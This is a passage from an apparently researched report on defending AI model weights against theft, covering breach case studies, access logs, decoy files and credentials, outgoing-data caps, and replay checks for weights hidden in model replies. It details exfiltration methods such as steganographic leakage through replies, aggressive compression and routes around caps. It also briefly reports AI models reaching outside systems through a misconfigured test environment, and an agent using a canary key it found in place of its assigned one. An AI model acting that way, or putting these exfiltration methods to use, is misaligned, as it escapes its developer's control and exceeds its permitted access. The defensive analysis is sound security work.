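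Other victims had much less evidence. Microsoft turned on the premium log for them after the discovery, but it couldn't recreate the earlier entries. It first told the Commerce Department that the hackers had got into the department's mail on June 21, but later records showed that they had got in on June 6. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre couldn't verify Microsoft's account of earlier activity, because the British victims didn't have the log either. After lawmakers criticised Microsoft for charging extra for logging, the company agreed in July 2023 to provide enhanced logging for free, CIO Dive reported.

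Microsoft never found out how the hackers had obtained the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including one that involved a quantum computer that could break encryption. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), published that September, gave a probable answer, which was that a system crash in 2021 had saved the key in a diagnostic file and the hackers had then taken the file through an engineer's account. "Due to log retention policies", the company had no logs with specific evidence of this. In March 2024 Microsoft issued a correction saying that it had not found any such file containing the key. It had told the Board about the mistake four months earlier.

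The Board recommended that Microsoft keep its logs for longer, but nobody knows whether the deleted logs showed how the hackers got the key. If they took it in a way that Microsoft wasn't recording, older logs would not have helped. The Board considered the loss of a key through unknown means far more serious than an ordinary loss, because the company can't tell whether it has closed the gap. A developer that finds its model on someone else's computer, with no record of how it got there, would be in the same position.

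The Board also thought that Microsoft could have detected the forged tokens without a customer's help. Google records most of the tokens it issues and checks incoming ones against that record, so a forged token would have no matching entry. This is like comparing approved loads with storage readings, but more precise, because every token either has an entry or doesn't. After Microsoft revoked the stolen key, any attempt to use it had to come from the hackers. A developer can similarly watch for requests for a retired model's key, since they have no routine purpose.

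Despite the similarities, the theft of weights would be harder to detect than this breach. The State Department caught the hackers because they had to use their forged tokens on Microsoft's servers. Someone who has stolen a model and its key never needs to contact the developer again, so the developer depends on a record of the theft itself, which Microsoft lacked.

### Linwei Ding: the evidence was in the log for 19 months

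Google had records of an insider copying documents, but didn't discover the copying until an event outside the company prompted it to search those records. Google had hired the insider, Linwei Ding, in 2019 as a software engineer to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. He took technical documents about chips and software, not model weights, and his job gave him permission to read the documents he took.

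The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how Google monitored its employees. The company logged their activity on its network, including transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. It also collected badge scans, login addresses and login confirmations, which software and analysts searched for signs of misuse. The security team received an alert if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while the employee's account was in use somewhere else. Another system monitored the network for confidential data leaving it.

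Ding uploaded documents to a personal account from May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) counted more than 500 files, and the later version more than 1,000. He copied the contents into a notes program and uploaded the notes as PDF files. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, this let him evade the system that checked for confidential data. Google's log recorded the uploads, but nobody recognised them as theft.

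On December 2, 2023, Ding uploaded more files, this time while he was in China, and Google noticed. On December 8, he told an investigator that he had uploaded them because he wanted evidence of his own work and that he had no plans to leave Google. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but didn't mention the earlier uploads. Google discovered those on December 29 by searching the history of his network activity, and the same search on December 8 would presumably have found them.

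A tip prompted the search, The Wire China reported. Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing in November as the chief executive of a Chinese startup. By the time Google found out, he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7. The discovery came 587 days after the first upload. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the copying, which is fair only for the December uploads. The year of copying came to light because Ding had promoted his company in public, which a spy who wanted to stay hidden would not have done.

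The investigation also found false entries in Google's door records. They showed Ding's badge being scanned at his office in the United States on December 4, 6 and 8, when he was in China. Google exposed the false entries by comparing them with an independent record, camera footage, which showed a colleague scanning the badge. *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that prosecutors identified the colleague at trial as Ding's former intern. A hash chain would have preserved these false entries just as well as true ones. A log of access to weights has the same weakness as the door records, because it identifies the credentials used but not the person using them.

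A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, a judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the theft counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding was sentenced to one day short of a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

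Weights should be easier to watch than Google's documents. Engineers read and copy technical documents all day, and Ding's lawyer pointed out that Google had marked even a cartoon "Confidential". Few people ever need to copy the weights, and terabytes of data are too large to paste into a notes program. But a developer could easily repeat the failure of December 8, when Google had caught an employee copying files but didn't yet know about the other thousand files. An alarm about one access to the weights should lead to a search of all other activity by the same person, on the same machine or with the same credentials.

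### How long to keep the log, and what developers disclose

Google could reconstruct Ding's copying because it still had the records. When it searched them, his last upload from the year of copying was 241 days old. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days would have found only the December uploads, which Ding had already explained away.

After Storm-0558, the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to their most important keys and analyse the logs continuously. It also recommended keeping the logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterwards, and thought that ten years or longer might be right for some valuable logs. The equivalent for model weights would be keeping the access log from the first checkpoint until at least two years after the developer retires the model. This would take little storage. If each entry takes up a kilobyte,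 a billion entries fill one terabyte, half the size of the model in the earlier example. Detailed records of all network traffic would take up far more space, so a developer might reasonably delete those sooner.

AI developers' public commitments are less specific. Anthropic listed two-party authorisation for access to weights among its controls when it activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, and its August 2026 risk report again lists two-person approval. This could mean that two people approve every load, or that they approve an employee's access once and the employee can then read the weights for months without asking again. Logs would be much better evidence under the stricter rule, because each load would have a stated purpose that someone could check. Because of the redactions in the risk report, outsiders can't tell whether this control has exceptions.

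Google DeepMind's policy recommends RAND levels that include logging access and tracking copies, but these are targets and don't show what the company actually does. A regulator couldn't tell from these targets or from Anthropic's list of controls who can release a decryption key alone, or how far back the log of key releases goes.

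## Planting decoy files and credentials

A canary is a decoy file, credential or record that no legitimate process should touch, so any use of it raises an alarm, usually through the access logs. The developer therefore largely avoids having to pick out a thief's reads from thousands of legitimate ones in those logs. An earlier paper, *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* by Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, proposed decoys as a way to catch insiders who steal information.

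The false-alarm rate can be low because decoys have no role in normal work, so honest people and programs rarely have a reason to use them. Accidental uses may still outnumber thefts. Suppose honest staff use a developer's decoys by accident five times a year, and an intruder uses one every ten years. There would be 50 false alarms for each real one. But a security team can thoroughly investigate five alarms a year, which it couldn't do with five thousand unusual reads of the real weights.

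### Four kinds of decoy

A decoy weight file has the name, size and location of a real checkpoint but contains worthless numbers. A decoy credential is a password or key that gives access to nothing valuable. A developer can also add a false entry to its model registry, which lists its models and where their files are. Another kind of decoy is a file that sends a signal over the internet when someone opens it, even on a computer outside the company.

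| Decoy | What triggers the alarm | Who sees the alarm | What the alarm proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight file | Reading or copying the file, or requesting its decryption key | The developer's security team | Someone reached that storage and touched the decoy |
| Credential | An attempt to log in with it | Whoever monitors the login system | Someone found the credential and tried it |
| Registry entry | Opening the entry or requesting the model it lists | Whoever monitors the registry | Someone looked through the catalogue |
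| Signalling file | Opening the file on a connected computer | Whoever runs the server that receives the signal | Someone opened a copy of the decoy |

An alarm from a decoy does not prove that anyone took the real weights. The intruder may have opened the decoy and left, or may already have copied a real model. A developer should therefore respond to an alarm by searching more widely, which Google was slow to do in Linwei Ding's case.

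*Koney* (2025) describes software that automatically puts decoy files and credentials into Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, and monitors attempts to open them.

Decoy credentials have an advantage over decoy files, because a thief normally has to try a credential on the developer's own systems to benefit from it. *PHANTOM* (2026) points out that this attempt can expose an intruder even if nobody noticed the original break-in. The stored secrets that OpenAI's agents could read in 2026 would have been a good place for a few decoys. Decoys would have been less useful against Velvet Ant, whose rigged login software collected the passwords that people typed in, because nobody types in a decoy password.

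Decoy files that send a signal when opened could in principle reveal a theft after the data has left the developer's systems. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a version for AI models that uses Pickle, a file format that can run code when a program loads the file. The added code looks up an internet address unique to that decoy, and Thinkst, the outside company that monitors the address, alerts the developer. The model otherwise works as before.

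A decoy Pickle file that sends a signal when loaded is unlikely to catch a careful thief. *WiP* (2024) notes that a signalling file may never send its signal if somebody reads it offline, and a state that has stolen a leading model has every reason to open it on an isolated computer first. Pickle files are also dangerous to load because they can run code, so NVIDIA prefers safer formats such as safetensors. If a developer has switched to those, a lone Pickle file will look out of place.

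### How likely a thief is to touch a decoy

Suppose a folder holds 20 weight files, 4 of which are decoys, and a thief who can't tell them apart opens 3 at random. There are 1,140 ways to choose 3 files from 20, and 560 of them avoid all the decoys. The chance of touching at least one decoy is therefore

$$1 - \frac{\binom{16}{3}}{\binom{20}{3}} = 1 - \frac{560}{1140} \approx 51\%$$

The alarm may still come too late. The first file the thief opens is a decoy only 20% of the time. In another 31% of cases, the thief opens at least one real file before the alarm goes off. If each file takes half an hour to copy, the developer may learn of the theft only after the thief has copied one real model.

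The result depends heavily on the thief's behaviour and on the number of decoys:

| Situation | Chance of touching a decoy |
|---|---|
| 4 decoys among 20 files, thief opens 1 | 20% |
| 4 decoys among 20 files, thief opens 3 | 51% |
| Same, but the thief recognises 2 of the decoys | 31% |
| 4 decoys among 20 files, thief opens 10 | 96% |
| 16 decoys among 32 files, thief opens 3 | 89% |
| Thief copies the whole folder | 100% |
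| Thief knows which file is the real model | 0% |
| Thief reads the weights from a running server | 0% |

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a formula for the chance of detecting a thief who takes a single item. With m real credentials and k decoys, that chance is k/(m + k) multiplied by the chance that the monitoring system notices when a decoy leaks. They warn that the first factor, the chance that the thief takes a decoy, can fall sharply if something about the real credential shows what it is for.

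Decoys are especially easy to spot among model weights. A thief usually wants one particular model, and the one that matters most is in use, so its files have a history of reads by inference servers that a decoy lacks. Anyone who can see that history can find the real file without opening the others. To fake it, the developer's own machines would have to keep reading the decoy, which would make an alarm triggered by those reads useless.

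A thief who controls an inference server doesn't need to search the storage system, because the server has already loaded the right weights into memory. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies such an attacker, who hides the weights in the model's ordinary replies. Adding decoy files to the storage system would not change the chance of detecting that theft.

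### Experiments with human attackers

*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the Tularosa Study, the largest controlled experiment on decoys. The analysis covers 123 professional red teamers, people whom companies hire to test their systems by attacking them. Each spent a day attacking a simulated network of 50 real machines. The researchers randomly assigned them to a network with or without 50 additional decoys, and told some in each group that there might be deception.

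Everyone who faced decoys set off an alarm before reporting a successful break-in to a real machine. Detection was easy in this test because half the machines were decoys, and sending a decoy a single packet of data was enough to trigger an alarm. An attacker with no particular target would start by scanning the whole network and could hardly avoid setting off an alarm, but an intruder who already knows where the weights are could skip the scan.

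The decoys still worked when the attackers had been warned, which is a more useful result for developers. Warned participants triggered their first alarm after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 for those without a warning, apparently because some went looking for the deception. But they made less progress after that, and only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the unwarned participants. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found no evidence that the warning led people to avoid logging in to decoys, and took the difference as a further sign that the warning had held them back. Thirteen participants without decoys took valuable files, compared with six with decoys, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

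*The Moonraker Study*, by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, gave 59 computer specialists a task closer to theft, finding a file on a small network and sending it out. For about half of them, the researchers added two decoy machines and made some commands return false results. This group succeeded significantly less often than the control group, 63% of whom completed the task. Those who succeeded took 106 minutes on average, compared with 76 in the control group. The experiment measured delay rather than detection. Most participants had no experience of attacking networks, so the effect on a skilled state team could be much smaller.

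There is also some evidence that decoys can expose insiders. *WiP* describes an experiment in which students played bankers who could earn a larger commission by improperly passing loan requests to a private lender. When 20% of the requests on the list were fake, the fakes led to the detection of every loan the students had diverted. Decoys may work less well against model theft, because a thief may need to open only one file, while the bankers had to handle many requests and so kept running into fakes.

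A decoy also has to look worth opening without looking like a trap. In *Honeyquest*, Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues (2024) showed 47 people listings of files and other technical data and asked what they would attack and what they would avoid. A decoy called "passwords.txt" tempted them in 46% of answers, but they marked it as a trap in 49%. "Backup.tar.gz" tempted them in 61%, and names like it aroused less suspicion. NVIDIA's sample code calls its decoy "super_secret_model", which is fine for a demonstration but probably a poor name for a real decoy.

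### Experiments with AI attackers

AI agents now carry out intrusions too, and in 2026 researchers began to measure how they react to decoys. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) first tested a small model on a server with decoys in several places and a real leaked key in another. In both runs with decoys, the model found the real key, exported the protected records in six steps and never touched a decoy.

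Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another small model, 20 with the leaked key in place, 20 with the leak closed, and 20 with a canary in place of the key. The model stole the records in all 20 sessions with the leak and in none of the others. The canary therefore prevented no more thefts than closing the leak did, but it identified the attacker in 19 of its 20 sessions. The model had been told where to look, which made it more likely to find the canary.

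*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger attackers on 40 vulnerable web applications. The researchers planted fake pages and secrets, and once a visitor touched one or sent a recognisable attack, a router diverted all that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. Successful attacks on the real applications by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 26 to 5. For ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies were already using, they fell from 20 to none, although nine of its 40 runs with the defence were invalid. ARTEX also reported a fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. Because the router also responded to attack patterns, the experiment doesn't show how much the decoys achieved by themselves.

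These results may not last if attackers learn to recognise decoys. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), an AI attack program called Rouxii recognised common open-source decoys 97% of the time when its instructions included clues about them, but only 19% of the time without the clues. A developer that uses off-the-shelf decoys should assume that attackers have studied them. *PHANTOM* offers a partial solution by tailoring decoy credentials to the organisation. In its tests, scanners would flag 13% of the tailored credentials, compared with 39% of those made from a template.

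No published study appears to have tested decoy weight files against people or AI agents. NVIDIA's article explains how to make a decoy weight file but reports no trial. *InferD* (2026) comes close with decoy inference servers, which imitate real ones without running a model and record what attackers try. *Let Them Steal* (2026) sets traps for distillation, not weight theft. The case for decoy weights therefore rests on experiments with decoy machines, documents and passwords, which an intruder has more reason to browse than weight files.

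### How decoys fail in practice

The engineers who manage the weights are the insiders best placed to steal them and the most likely to know which files are decoys. Even an insider who knows nothing about the decoys may never come across one if, like Ding, he has little need to search through files.

Backup programs and virus scanners read every file they can reach. A nightly backup would set off a decoy's alarm each time it ran, so the developer will want to exempt the backup program's account. An intruder who takes over that account can then copy everything without raising an alarm. Limiting the exemption to one machine at a scheduled hour leaves a smaller gap, and the developer can still raise an alarm if anyone restores the decoy from the backup.

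AI agents weaken the assumption that honest users leave decoys alone. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a canary key it found instead, and lost its access. Ghifiardi recommends treating such an alarm as strong but inconclusive evidence and responding with a reversible measure, such as a 15-minute block. Legitimate agents that use decoys could become a common source of false alarms for a developer whose agents work on the same clusters as its weights.

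Decoys also become less convincing over time. A fake 2-terabyte checkpoint looks wrong once the real ones have grown to 5 terabytes, and a password for a system that the company has shut down tempts nobody. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre ran a trial with 121 organisations and concluded that decoys need constant adjustment. It also warned that badly configured decoys can miss threats and create a false sense of security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. But when staff update decoys more often, more people learn where the decoys are.

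### Canaries held by an auditor or regulator

An outside auditor could control canaries that the developer's ordinary staff don't know about. These would help catch insiders who know about the company's own decoys. The alarm would go to the auditor, so the developer could not ignore it or keep it from the regulator. This is technically feasible, since the alarm in NVIDIA's design already goes through an outside company.

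Most objections to planting decoys concern access. To plant a convincing decoy next to the weights, the auditor needs permission to write files in the developer's most sensitive systems, which gives a thief one more account to steal. Sending an alarm out of an isolated network requires an outbound connection, and the developer would rather have none. A list of every developer's decoys would also be valuable to a spy, who might find it easier to steal from a regulator than from the developers. Engineers who come across an unexplained multi-terabyte file will investigate it or delete it, and the regulator would have to deal with every such accident.

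As a compromise, the auditor could choose the decoys' names and locations, two or three members of the developer's security team could install them, and the alarms could go to both sides. Those few employees would still know which files and credentials were decoys, so this arrangement would not catch them if they stole the weights.

A weaker version needs no outside access. The developer gives the auditor a hash of its list of decoys plus a long random number, which prevents anyone from testing guesses against the hash. After an incident, or at a yearly audit, the developer hands over the list and the number. The auditor uses the hash to confirm that nobody has altered the list, then searches the access log for contacts with the decoys that the developer never reported. This would come too late to stop a theft, but it would make an alarm harder for the developer to hide.

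## Limiting and measuring outgoing data

A thief who gets past the logs and decoys still has to get terabytes of data out of the data centre. A developer can slow this down with a cap on how much data can leave in a given time, and can install a meter to measure how much leaves.

Suppose a 3.6-terabyte model sits in a data centre whose only outgoing link has a cap of 100 gigabytes a day. A thief who controlled every machine inside would still need at least 36 days to send out the whole model, and doing it that fast would use the entire cap, so customers would get no replies. Using a tenth of the cap would be less conspicuous but would take almost a year. The cap therefore gives the developer more time to detect the theft through its logs, meters and staff.

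*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published in 2024 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for such caps. It suggests splitting the light in the outgoing fibre-optic cable so that several separate meters each receive all the traffic. The meters would have a display instead of an internet connection, and some could use specially made hardware, so an intruder would find it hard to falsify all their readings. In case these measures failed, the cable itself could be made too slow to carry the whole model quickly.

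The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also puts the cap in hardware, so that it still holds if an intruder gets past every detector. Organisations would have to test the cap by trying to get data out. The standard assumes that the model is much larger than the data that needs to leave, and calls for other controls where it isn't.

### How much a text service sends out

Each user of an AI service receives little data as text, but the total across all users can be large. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume that 100 million daily users receive an average of ten pages each, or about 30 kilobytes. That would total 3 terabytes a day, nearly the size of the 3.6-terabyte model in their calculations.

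*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), a blog post, reaches a similar result for OpenAI. It estimates that the company's daily text output and a leading model are each roughly 1 terabyte. Under a cap that let all the replies through, a thief who took over the entire flow could therefore send out the model in about a day. The output figure is a guess scaled up from another company's traffic. A reader of the post put both the model and the daily output of a single data centre at 1 to 10 terabytes, which gives about the same ratio.

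Model weights are enormous compared with the data one customer receives, but not compared with everything a large service sends out. Caps on individual servers therefore slow a thief more than a cap on the whole service. If 500 groups of servers share a terabyte of daily text output, each group needs to send only 2 gigabytes a day, and a thief who controls one group would need 500 days to send a 1-terabyte model. This works only if the thief doesn't control the equipment that enforces the cap.

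A developer can also tighten the cap by compressing the replies. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested this by placing the same small language model on both sides of the link, so that the sender only has to transmit what the small model could not predict. Real chatbot conversations shrank to 18% of their original size, and to 9% when the small model had extra training on the topic. At 9%, the one-day delay becomes about 11 days.

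In a more extreme version, the small model writes the reply and the large protected model answers ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits have to leave. This fixed 23% to 72% of the small model's errors on easier sets of problems that the large model could solve, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. On the easier sets, the small model did about as well when it answered its own questions. According to the blog post, the method isn't ready for real use.

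Developers can also reduce outgoing data in simpler ways. Redwood Research points out that a developer never has to send a customer's own text back and can usually avoid sending out the model's intermediate reasoning. But a developer that sells access to that reasoning, or to long pieces of code, can't lower the cap as far.

### What Anthropic has announced

Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" with its ASL-3 standard on May 22, 2025 (date from Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the controls restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block the traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company also said that setting up the controls forced it to learn how data leaves its systems, which helped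 it detect and respond to other problems.

In the announcement, Anthropic said it expected to reach limits low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before being caught, but only "over time". In a longer report on the same protections, it called the controls experimental and described them as a step towards networks with no outside connection, which it thought might eventually be necessary.

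In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed egress controls first among its notable security measures and said they make stealing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The same list includes a control that stops anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's secure perimeter. Without it, a thief could first move the weights to a place where outgoing data isn't capped.

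None of these statements gives the size of the cap, so an outsider can't work out how long a theft would take. Limits of 50 gigabytes a day and 5 terabytes a day would both fit them.

### Calculating the time a theft would take

Brown and colleagues consider a thief who already controls an inference server and hides pieces of the weights in replies to accounts that the thief also controls. They calculate the number of days the theft would take as

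$$T = \frac{M \times c}{E \times N \times s}$$

M is the size of the model in bits, and c is the fraction of that size that remains after compression. E is the number of bits that the service sends to each account per day, N is the number of accounts the thief uses, and s is the fraction of those bits that can carry hidden data. If p is the chance that the developer detects the theft on any one day, the thief's chance of finishing unseen is

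$$(1 - p)^T$$

Their model has 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, so M is 2.88 × 10^13. The thief uses 200,000 accounts, each receiving 240,000 bits of text a day, and can use a tenth of those bits, which comes to 4.8 billion bits, or 600 megabytes, a day. At that rate, stealing the uncompressed model takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. With a detection chance of 0.1% a day, the thief has only about one chance in 400 of finishing undetected.

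If the thief can compress the weights to one thirty-second of their size, the theft takes about 188 days and the chance of detection falls to 17%. The result changes even more if the service also sends out images, sound or video, because these take up far more data than text:

| What each account receives per day | Time at full size | Chance of detection | Time at 1/32 of the size | Chance of detection |
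|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 99.8% | 188 days | 17% |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 11% | 3.7 days | 0.4% |
| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 0.6% | 4.5 hours | Under 0.1% |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | Under 0.1% | 7 minutes | Under 0.1% |

Sending one image a day therefore helps the thief more than compressing the weights 32-fold does when only text is sent. A developer can avoid much of this added risk by generating images, speech and video on separate machines that don't hold the language model's weights. The machines with the weights need to send out only text, so their cap on outgoing data can stay low.

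A meter wouldn't detect the theft in this calculation, because the hidden data replaces part of the normal replies and the total volume stays the same. It would detect a cruder theft that sent the weights as additional traffic, if the addition were large enough. If a service normally sends 3 terabytes a day, an extra terabyte is easy to see, but an extra 600 megabytes adds only 0.02% and could pass for normal variation.

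### How far a thief can shrink the weights

Developers compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work immediately. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it with further training. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* (Brown and Mazeika, 2024) reported that this allowed 16-fold compression with little loss.

The 2026 paper tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights. The original model answered 56.5% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge where guessing scores about 25%. After compression from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 and some retraining, it scored 54.9%. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although the figures give about 14-fold.

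Results for stronger compression are less certain. The 32-fold case in their calculation means 0.5 bits per weight, which they didn't test on this model. Its score had already fallen to 48.4% at 0.58 bits. A model with 7 billion weights lost more of its score, which fell from 70.5% to 65.5% at 3.01 bits per weight and to 48.5% at about 1.5. That model had a twentieth of the retraining, so its size may not be why it lost more.

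The suggestion that larger models might shrink 100-fold or more is based on a different kind of evidence, how closely the restored weights match the originals. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 70 billion weights 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight, and found that the match was still close. But they didn't run full tests of what the restored model could do. Small errors in the weights suggest that a thief could recover a useful model, but they don't guarantee it.

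The amount of compression makes a big difference to the time a theft takes. The following table applies each level to the text-only theft of the 1.8-trillion-weight model:

| Bits per weight | Evidence that the copy would work | Days | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.01 | A 7-billion-weight model lost 5 points on MMLU | 1,129 | 68% |
| 1.15 | A 1.5-billion-weight model lost 1.6 points | 431 | 35% |
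| 0.58 | The same model lost 8.1 points | 218 | 20% |
| 0.5 | None directly; assumed in the calculation | 188 | 17% |
| 0.1 | Small errors in the weights of a 70-billion-weight model | 38 | 4% |

Even the upper rows are extrapolations, since nobody has published such a test on a model with more than a trillion weights. A developer should still set its cap based on the smallest copy that might be useful. Dividing the model's full size by the cap would overestimate how long a thief needs to get a useful copy out.

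Making the weights harder to compress hasn't helped much so far. Brown and colleagues trained a small model to resist compression, but this increased the time needed to steal it by only 3% to 10%. At 10%, a theft that would have taken 188 days would take 206. They also tried rearranging the weights regularly so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. A thief can partly undo this, although recovering a whole model proved much harder than recovering a single layer. Brown and colleagues considered a watermark more promising, but it helps identify a stolen copy rather than stop the theft.

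### Where the calculation could go wrong

The daily detection chance of 0.1% is an assumption, and Brown and colleagues say the right value depends heavily on the situation. If the daily chance were 1%, the developer would have an 85% chance of detecting the 188-day theft, instead of 17%. If it were 0.01%, the developer would have a 2% chance.

The chance of detection probably also depends on what the thief does, which the formula ignores. A thief who doubles the number of accounts needs half as many days, but may be twice as likely to attract attention each day. In that case, the overall chance of detection stays at 17%. Compression would still lower it, because there is less to send, but adding accounts would not. The very low detection chances for services with images and video are doubtful, because a thief who moves that much hidden data may be much easier to notice.

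A more serious problem is that the formula treats every day as a new chance to catch the thief. A detector that misses a method on the first day will probably miss it on the hundredth too. Suppose half of all thieves use a method that the developer's detectors always miss, while the other half face a 0.2% chance of detection each day. The average chance of detection on the first day is still 0.1%. But over 6,000 days, the overall chance of finishing the theft is 50% instead of 0.25%, because the first group always succeeds. Intruders do sometimes stay for a long time, as in the BRICKSTORM campaign, but the extra time helps the developer only if it has a detector that can detect this kind of theft or keeps adding new ones.

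Brown and colleagues also exclude a thief who bypasses the cap by carrying the weights out on a drive. A 2024 Redwood Research article estimated a chance of about 25% that upload limits could cheaply prevent every theft that doesn't get past physical security, and a 60% chance that serious work on limits and compression would at least provide a useful line of defence. The author said he was not a security expert, so these are informed guesses.

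Strict caps can lead staff to move more data by hand. Under the *SL5 Standard*, any transfer too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives, so staff might regularly carry complete copies of a model between buildings. A thief would need only one of these drives and the key. The developer would have to track every drive as carefully as it tracks copies on its servers. The standard also acknowledges that its cap might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites.

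The calculated minimum time is also wrong if the weights have a second route out. In February 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If each of the four had its own link capped at 100 gigabytes a day, a thief who got into all of them could take a quarter of the weights from each and finish in nine days instead of 36. Anthropic hasn't said publicly whether the same limits apply everywhere.

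A cloud company may also control the network equipment that enforces the cap. Anthropic has committed to protecting weights against corporate espionage teams, and *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical blog post, argues that this includes teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. If one of these companies could raise the cap without Anthropic's knowledge, the cap would offer little protection against that company's staff.

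Organisations can also be wrong about which machines can send data out. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, its models got into other companies' systems because a misconfigured test environment, run by an outside firm, let them reach the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). No weights got out, and a test environment is not a production data centre. But a developer that relies on a cap needs to look for connections missing from its network diagram by trying to send data out from each machine that can read the weights.

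### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

In their 2025 paper on theft from inference servers, Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of theft, which call for different responses.

A fast theft finishes before people can intervene, perhaps within hours. For example, an intruder who controls 10,000 servers could take a different ten-thousandth of the weights from each, which for a 3.6-terabyte model is only 360 megabytes per server. Only a cap on outgoing data that is already in place, or a system that cuts the connection automatically, could stop this. An automatic system has to act on weak evidence, and every false alarm interrupts service for customers. A hard cap doesn't interrupt service as long as normal traffic stays below it.

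Caps are most useful for turning fast thefts into intermediate ones, which take days or weeks. Staff then have time to investigate an alarm, cancel the intruder's access and disconnect servers, if somebody looks at the alarm soon enough. The 3.7-day theft in the earlier table could begin and end between a security team's weekly reviews of unusual traffic.

A slow theft takes months or years, and by the end the model may no longer be worth much to a commercial rival. The developer can also prevent most of the damage even if it catches the theft late. If it discovers a 188-day theft on day 100, the thief has just over half of the compressed copy, which Brown and colleagues assume is far less valuable than a complete one. But a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would remain dangerous even when it is old, so the developer would want a cap low enough that the theft would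 take longer than anyone could plausibly sustain it.

A thief can steal small secrets quickly even when outgoing data is limited. For example, some companies specialise a model with public weights for their work by adding a private adapter, a small set of extra weights. According to *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 100-megabyte adapter could leave in 2.4 hours through a link that carries a gigabyte a day. Notes on how a developer trains its models could also leave quickly.

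### When a meter can rule out a theft

Even when most detectors find nothing, a theft may still have happened, but a meter on outgoing data can sometimes rule out theft over the network. Rinberg and colleagues point out in their compression paper that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes from it, whatever method they used.

A 3.6-terabyte model used only for internal research would still take up 22.5 gigabytes after 160-fold compression, the most extreme case that Brown and colleagues suggest. If reliable meters show that just 20 gigabytes have left the site since the first checkpoint, a complete copy cannot have gone out over the network unless someone has found a way to compress it further. A regulator could accept this as strong evidence against theft after confirming that the meters cover every exit and that the developer can account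 for every drive.

The same reasoning doesn't work for a large commercial service, because one that sends out 3 terabytes of text a day would pass 20 gigabytes in less than ten minutes. Its meter could still show that nobody had sent a large amount of extra data, but someone would have to check the replies to rule out a theft hidden in them.

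## Replaying model replies to find hidden data

An intruder can hide pieces of the weights in the wording of a model's replies. A meter on outgoing data can't detect them, and a commercial service can't stop sending replies. Filters for strange text can flag long strings of digits, or wording to which a language model assigns a very low probability. They don't help much, though, because a capable thief can hide data in text that reads normally, as Rinberg and colleagues note in their 2025 paper on theft from inference servers.

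A replay check is stricter. The developer reruns a logged request on a trusted computer and compares the recorded reply with what the model should have written. A model can answer the same question in many ways, but its random choices all depend on one number, the seed, so anyone who has the seed can work out almost every word of the reply.

### How the check works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a small program called a sampler then picks one, partly at random. In vLLM, a widely used program for running models, the sampler adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

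$$t = \arg\max_i \,(\ell_i + T \cdot g_i)$$

Here ℓ_i is the score for token i and g_i is its noise. T is the temperature, which controls how much the noise matters. The sampler generates the noise from the seed, so the same seed always gives the same noise.

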